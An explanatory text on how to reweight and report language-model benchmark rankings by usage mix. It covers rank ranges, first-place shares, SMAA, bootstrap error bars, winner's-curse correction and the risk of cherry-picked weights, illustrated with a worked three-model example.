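This problem is large for the three-slice benchmark. Programming, mathematical calculation and writing together make up only about 31% of ChatGPT messages. Model B leads by about 11 points on these tasks, but the benchmark has no items for the other 69%, which is mostly advice and requests for information. Rescaling the three shares to add up to 100% would produce a score that ignores most of what people do. If Model A led by more than about 5 points on the rest, it would score higher overall.

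Benchmarks often lack prompts in languages that a model's users write in. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. An English benchmark therefore leaves out most of what those users ask.

A benchmark would also need a great many slices to cover most work in detail. Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai in its January report, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. In its March report, the top ten accounted for 19%. Broad slices can cover the remaining four fifths, but only by treating many different tasks as equivalent.

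### Items that differ from real requests

Reweighting assumes that the gap between two models on a slice's items is the same as the gap on real requests in that slice. This may be false even when the slice has plenty of items. In about two thirds of the writing messages in the ChatGPT data, users ask the model to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise change text they supply. If a benchmark's writing items are all prompts for original stories and essays, tripling their weight gives more influence to tasks that make up a minority of users' writing requests.

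Test prompts can also differ from real use in the form of the conversation. Most benchmark items are a single prompt, but Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A model that writes an excellent first draft may be poor at revising it repeatedly.

Finer slices reduce this problem. The operator could split writing into editing and original work, and compare their shares in the log and in the benchmark. But each split leaves fewer items per slice, makes some weighting factors larger, and may leave some slices with no items. Grading real requests is a better check, though it takes more than a handful. If one of two models succeeds and the other fails on 30% of requests, grading 50 requests estimates the gap in their success rates with a standard error of up to about 8 points, which is enough to detect a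 badly mismatched slice but not a modest difference.

### Mixes that change

Weights based on a usage log reflect how people used the model when the log was recorded, and that use can change. In the ChatGPT data, writing's share fell by 12 percentage points in a year. If the same amount of weight moved from writing to mathematics in the three-slice example, B's lead would shrink from 8 points to 5. B would still be the right choice, but a model with a 2-point lead would fall behind after the same 3-point change.

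Some of the drift occurs because people take their requests to other tools. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell because programmers had moved to tools such as coding agents, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about Codex. Coding may therefore deserve less weight for the chat product but more for the company as a whole.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* measures drift by comparing the text of prompts, using English conversations from WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024. Its main measure, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean two sets of prompts are more alike. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and the score fell as the periods grew further apart. Prompts from different regions averaged only 0.05.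 In a small sample that the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions, a change that wouldn't show up in the share of prompts on each topic.

A large shift in prompts doesn't necessarily have large effects. The researchers trained small models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts like those in the test. Models trained on out-of-date prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on prompts from a different group of users lost 87%, even though the groups' prompts were slightly more alike, at 0.61, than prompts from different periods. These results are about training, not ranking existing models, but they are a good reason to recompute the scores with new weights instead of judging the effect from the size of the shift.

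### Frequency and importance

A category's share of requests measures how often people need that kind of help, but not how much it matters to them. A travel help desk might receive one message about a medical emergency abroad for every thousand about seat selection, but it would still need to consider how well a model handles emergencies when choosing one.

If answers are simply right or wrong, an evaluator can multiply each slice's share of requests by the harm a wrong answer does there, then rescale the results to sum to 1. The model with the highest weighted score has the lowest expected harm from errors. In the three-slice example, B leads by 8 points when all errors are equally harmful. The models tie if a mistake in mathematics is five times as harmful as one in coding or writing, and A is the better choice if it is more harmful than that.

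The importance of a task usually has to be guessed. Token use (the amount of text a model processes, counted in units called tokens) can be measured, but it is an imperfect substitute because a short answer about a drug interaction can matter more than a long program. Anthropic reports that work conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while explanations use about a fifth as many. Weighting by tokens would therefore count an app at least 15 times as much as an explanation. Token use tends to rise with the pay of the occupation that normally does the task, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

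## Reporting how far a ranking depends on the weights

The makers of a leaderboard rarely know what its readers will use the models for, so they can't choose one set of weights that suits everyone. They can instead publish the ranking under many weightings and report how much it changes. Makers of country rankings have long faced the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that there is no objective way to set weights, but that this doesn't make composite scores invalid if the whole process is transparent. It advises recomputing an index with different indicators, scales, weights and averaging rules, and notes that analysts usually report the results as rankings with uncertainty bounds. A 2017 JRC audit added such bounds to the country ranks in an index of governments' commitment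 to reducing inequality.

### Fixing the weightings in advance

The order of the steps matters, because someone who has already seen the rankings can pick weights that produce a favourite result.

1. Publish every model's score on every item, with a label for the item's slice. Slice averages are enough for reweighting the slices, but readers need item scores to define their own slices or estimate sampling error.
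2. State the claim that the ranking should support and the target distribution behind it.
3. Write down a few use profiles, each a set of slice weights for one kind of user, and a rule for drawing random slice weights. Usage logs are the best source for the profiles.
4. Score the models, then recompute the ranking under each profile and about 10,000 random weightings, using the same weights for every model. That many draws estimates a share of weightings to within about one percentage point.
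5. Report the results for all of these weightings, including any awkward ones.

Many benchmarks already have public results, so their makers can't choose weights before seeing how models scored. They can still base the weight profiles on usage data and justify each one without mentioning any model's score.

The claim in step 2 can change how much to trust the ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks for AI agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The paper measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking contains no noise relevant to the claim. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994 on individual benchmarks. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold for other scaffolds too,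 scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Data that are good evidence about which agent to buy can therefore be poor evidence about which model is best.

The random weights in step 3 belong on slices. Random weights on single items, which Ailem and colleagues used, mostly re-estimate sampling error.

### What to report

A model's rank range is its best and worst position across a stated set of weightings. Reports should give the range together with that set, because a model may rank first under all four profiles but not under a more extreme mix. If the weightings are drawn at random, they can also miss positions the model rarely takes, so the range may widen with more draws.

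The first-place share is the fraction of random weightings in which a model ranks first. A pairwise share is the fraction in which one model beats another. Ailem and colleagues published a grid of pairwise shares for each of their benchmarks and proposed the calculation as a routine check. The same grid can be computed for slice weights.

For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the report should also give the smallest shift of weight that produces a tie. If the leader is ahead by G overall, and its slice gaps run from g_min to g_max, the cheapest way to erase the lead is to move weight from its best slice to its worst:

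smallest shift = G / (g_max − g_min)

This holds as long as the best slice's weight is at least that large. If g_min is zero or positive, the leader dominates, and the report should list the pair as settled for every weighting of these slices.

### A sample report for three models

On the earlier benchmark of mathematics, coding and writing items, Model A scores 80%, 60% and 50%, and Model B scores 70%, 65% and 65%. A new Model C scores 60%, 55% and 45%. The profiles below are invented.

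| Profile | Mathematics / coding / writing | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own mix | 50 / 30 / 20 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 55.5 | A, B, C |
| Mathematics tutor | 80 / 10 / 10 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 58.0 | A, B, C |
| Coding assistant | 20 / 70 / 10 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 55.0 | B, A, C |
| Writing assistant | 20 / 20 / 60 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 | B, A, C |

For the random weightings, suppose the makers treat every possible mix of the three slices as equally likely.

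| Model | Rank range | Ranks first | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 | 26.7% | – | 26.7% | 100% |
| B | 1 to 2 | 73.3% | 73.3% | – | 100% |
| C | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

A and B tie if 2 percentage points of weight move from mathematics to writing (0.5/25 = 0.02). A and B each score at least as high as C in every category, so no choice of weights can rank C above either of them.

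A leaderboard that printed only the first row of the profiles would rank A first. The full report shows that C can be ruled out on quality, A suits people who mostly need mathematics, and B is better for most other mixes.

### The triangle behind the shares

The shares can be explained geometrically with a triangle that has one corner for each slice. Every point in the triangle stands for a weighting. A corner gives one slice all the weight, the middle of an edge splits the weight evenly between two slices, and the centre gives each slice a third.

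A and B tie along a straight line that cuts off the mathematics corner. On the edge from mathematics to coding, A's lead falls steadily from 10 points to −5, so it reaches zero after 10/15, or two thirds, of the way. On the edge from mathematics to writing, it falls from 10 to −15 and reaches zero after 10/25, or two fifths. The small triangle that the line cuts off shares a corner with the large one, so its share of the area is the product of the two fractions:

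2/3 × 2/5 = 4/15 = 26.7%

The benchmark's own mix lies just inside this small triangle, so A leads on the leaderboard but loses under most other weightings. No line separates C from the other models because C never ties with either of them. With more slices, the same product works for any pair in which one model leads on only one slice, with one fraction for each slice on which that model trails.

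Decision analysts have used this idea since the 1990s. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) proposed stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis for groups that can't or won't agree on weights. An analyst works out which weights would make each option the best, without asking the group for any. An option's acceptability index is equivalent to a model's first-place share on a leaderboard. Its central weights are the average of the weightings in which it wins, and describe the preferences of a typical supporter.

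Model A's central weights are 64% for mathematics, 22% for coding and 13% for writing. Model B's are 22%, 37% and 41%. Readers may find these weights more useful than the shares, because they can compare the weights with their own needs. *SMAA-2* (2001) extended the method from first place to every rank. Van Valkenhoef's free software package, smaa, computes both rank shares and central weights by simulation.

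Database researchers have used similar geometry, measuring a ranking's stability by the size of the region of weightings that produces it. Each region is defined by a set of linear inequalities, one for each pair of models, so it has flat sides and a leaderboard can describe it by its corners. In the example, only two complete rankings are possible. The order A, B, C covers 26.7% of the triangle, and B, A, C covers the rest.

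### Keeping sampling error separate

The sample report so far treats the slice scores as exact. Each score comes from a few hundred items, so the report also needs error bars, which should keep chance variation from the choice of items separate from the effect of different weights.

An evaluator can separate sampling error from the effect of the weights by holding a weighting fixed and bootstrapping the items within each slice. Every resample has 500 mathematics items, 300 coding items and 200 writing items, as the benchmark does. The evaluator scores all the models on the same resampled items, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. The evaluator then recomputes the slice scores, applies the fixed weights, and repeats the process a few thousand times.

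Suppose that exactly one of A and B is right on 18% of the items in every slice. A normal approximation to the bootstrap then gives these results:

| Profile | A's lead over B | Standard error | Resamples in which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own mix | +0.5 | 1.3 | 65% |
| Mathematics tutor | +6.0 | 1.5 | over 99.9% |
| Coding assistant | −3.0 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Writing assistant | −8.0 | 1.8 | under 0.1% |

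A and B are hard to tell apart on the benchmark's own mix of prompts, but A scores clearly higher with the tutor's weights and B with the writing assistant's. Anyone who saw only the first row might call the models equivalent, which would mislead both of those users.

*Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in an online guide to composite indicators, distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which puts intervals around scores and ranks, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies which assumptions produce those intervals. In the three-slice example, if we draw the slice weights uniformly at random and resample the items at the same time, the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The weights account for about 90% of the variance and the choice of items for about 10%, so writing thousands of new items in the same three slices could remove at most that 10%.

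The first-place shares have sampling error too. A's share depends on the gap between A and B in each slice, and the coding gap of 5 points has a standard error of 2.4. Carrying the uncertainty in all three gaps through the formula gives A's share a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the decimal place in 26.7% means little. A's dominance over C is also subject to sampling error, because A leads by only 5 points in coding and in writing. If exactly one of A and C is right on 18% of the items in those slices, C overtakes A in at least one of the two slices in about 7% of resamples.

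Medical researchers also separate uncertainty about scores from uncertainty about weights when they compare a drug's benefits with its risks. According to IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, analysts handle the first by simulation and the second by letting the weights take any value.

### How luck inflates the top score

Sampling error also inflates the top score on a leaderboard. The test items are more likely to have happened to favor the highest-scoring model than the others, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This bias is called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* measures it on 14 language model benchmarks and proposes a standard report called RULER.

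RULER estimates how much the top score is inflated by resampling the benchmark's tasks. From N tasks, it draws about N^0.9 with replacement (268 for a benchmark of 500), ranks the models on that sample, and records how much higher the sample's winner scores there than on the full benchmark. It averages this excess over 5,000 samples and, for the 500-task benchmark, multiplies the average by √(268/500) to allow for the extra noise in a smaller sample. Drawing fewer than N tasks helps when models are nearly tied, because an ordinary bootstrap treats small observed differences as real. In a simulation with known abilities, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. RULER reduced this error to 0.21 points, and the ordinary bootstrap to 0.46.

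On SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, two of 173 systems tied for first place with scores of 79.2%. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed system ranked first in 26.4%. RULER gives each system an interval containing at least 80% of its sampled ranks, and both leaders' intervals ran from 1 to 6. It then groups neighbouring systems into one tier as long as their intervals all share at least one rank. The top tier had 13 systems with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals.

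RULER lowers the two leaders' scores by 0.90 points. In the paper's robustness tests, the correction for first place is 1.12 points. The figures apparently differ because the main result averages the corrections for first and second place when two systems tie. Even 0.90 points is large for this leaderboard, where seven of the top score's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 benchmarks had more than one system in the top tier. The researchers checked the method by ranking systems on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average absolute error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. RULER can overcorrect when the leader is far ahead. In a test with two models 10 points apart, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18.

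In the three-slice example, luck would inflate the winner's score by about half a point on average, as much as A's lead on the benchmark's own mix.

RULER's intervals account for chance in which tasks are drawn for a benchmark with a given mix. A second version resamples within each of SWE-bench's 12 software projects, much like the bootstrap within slices. It changed the correction from 1.12 to 1.20 points and reduced the top tier from 13 systems to 12. A third version, which shifts all the tasks from one project together, gave a correction of 1.16 points but a top tier of only 4 systems. The resampling method can therefore affect ranks a good deal even when it barely affects scores. But all three versions stay centred on the benchmark's own mix, in which Django has nearly half of the weight, so a company that doesn't use Django still needs to see the ranking under other weights.

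Adding tasks would reduce the inflation slowly. The researchers estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified needs about 630 tasks to reduce it to 1 point and about 2,500 to reduce it to half a point. Some uncertainty would remain with any number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1, because the benchmarks cover so few scaffolds.

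### Letting readers set the weights

A static report can include only a few profiles, so some researchers let readers enter their own. Jung and colleagues built a web tool for the Arena votes that they had sorted into topics. In one panel, the reader picks topics from a tree, removes irrelevant subtopics and can give some topics double weight. The other panel ranks the models on that selection and colours each model's win rate on each topic, which makes unusual strengths easy to spot. Clicking a win rate shows the prompts it is based on.

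Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI models tested the tool. They included AI engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer. In a 45-minute session, each participant used the tool to choose one of ten models for a particular job, such as tutoring or customer service, while thinking aloud.

Participants used the weights with some care. One, who was choosing a model for mathematics education, left out topics too advanced for the intended students. The same person gave little importance to MiniMax's poor performance at comparing decimals, since students could probably do that themselves. Another participant ignored a 100% win rate for Kimi because it came from too few votes, and a third added related topics to get a larger sample. Someone who had thought Claude Opus was the best model found Gemini Pro ahead on the topics they cared about.

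This is encouraging evidence that people can work with slice weights and want to see sample sizes and example prompts beside them. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody tested the chosen models on the participants' own work, so it doesn't show whether the tool led to better choices.

The tool also updates the ranking after every change, which conflicts with fixing the weights in advance. Jung and colleagues did this deliberately, because they think people can't fully specify what they need before they start exploring. This approach seems right for a team choosing a model for itself, which has little to gain from a flattering ranking. But expectations can still influence the result. One participant had read online that Gemini was strong overall and Grok was good at creative writing, and then found both patterns in the results. A person with such expectations may stop adjusting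 the weights as soon as the ranking matches what they expected. A tool could reduce this risk by hiding the ranking until the reader has saved a first set of weights, then recording later changes.

### Weights picked to favour a model

The risk is greater when the person choosing the weights wants to persuade someone. Jung and colleagues warn that user-defined weights may reflect narrow aims or an organisation's biases. For example, model A's developer could publish only the tutoring profile and announce a 6-point lead.

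Fixed profiles make this harder, and published item scores let a rival or a journalist recompute the result. The shares also help, because readers can see that A ranks first for only about a quarter of the possible mixes. C's developer couldn't put C first with any choice of weights on these slices.

Slices are easier to manipulate than weights. Suppose A's developer splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and every model scores the same on both. With four slices and uniform random weights, mathematics gets half the weight on average, and A's first-place share rises from 26.7% to 51.6%. If B's developer splits writing in two instead, A's share drops to 10.7%. The models and their answers are the same in all three cases. Splits like these don't affect the dominance results or the use profiles, since a profile can divide a slice's weight between its parts. Evaluators should therefore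 fix the slices before the weights, and readers should trust use profiles and dominance results more than first-place shares.

### A random family is also a choice

Even with fixed slices, the shares depend on the rule for drawing weights. The table applies different rules to the three-slice example.

| Rule for drawing the weights | A ranks first | B ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Every weighting equally likely | 26.7% | 73.3% |
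| The same, with at least 10% for each slice | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| The same, with at least 20% for each slice | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with no slice above 50% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Separate random numbers from 0 to 1, divided by their total | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| Mathematics weighted most and writing least | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The JRC handbook tests how weights affect an index's correlation with other variables by drawing a separate uniform random number for each weight, then dividing each number by their sum. This method favours even mixes of weights over extreme ones. Drawing the numbers from an exponential distribution instead makes all mixes equally likely.

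None of these shares is the probability that A is the best model for a randomly chosen user. To estimate that, an evaluator would need data on how users' mixes vary and could then sample from the real mixes. Without such data, the most defensible approach is to publish the shares under two or three rules. If a model leads under all of them, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the leader changes, as it does in the last row, the evaluator can explain what a user would have to believe to prefer each model.

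Partial knowledge of the weights is often enough to choose a model. For example, someone who knows only that they need mathematics more than coding, and coding more than writing, should probably choose A. Van Valkenhoef's package works with another package, hitandrun, which samples weights that satisfy constraints like these.

An organisation could also replace the random rule with a panel of experts. The JRC handbook describes a method in which each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators, giving more to the important ones. The method works for up to 10 or 12 indicators but becomes too taxing with more. A leaderboard could treat each expert's allocation as a profile and report how many profiles put each model first.

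### When a reader needs one number

Some readers have no time for a table of profiles, and a company usually has to pick one model. If it knows how it will use the model, it needs only each model's score for its own profile, with an error bar. The shares help it choose only if it is unsure of its mix of prompts.

A public leaderboard can still show a headline score, labelled with the target it represents, above the rest of the report. Averaging over random weightings doesn't make the headline more neutral. Scores are weighted sums, so a model's average score over all weightings equals its score at the average weights. With uniform draws, the average weight is a third for each slice, so the simulation would only reproduce B's 66.7% and A's 63.3%.

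First-place shares are a worse headline figure because they can underrate a model that is a good compromise. In the earlier example of three models compared on coding and writing, two specialists each win 80% of votes on one slice and 40% on the other, while a third model wins 65% on both. If every mix of the two slices is equally likely, each specialist ranks first in 37.5% of weightings and the third model in only 25%. But the third model never ranks below second, beats each specialist in 62.5% of weightings, and has the highest average score. A company that needs one model for both programmers and writers, and doesn't know how many of each it will have, would probably be better off with the third model.
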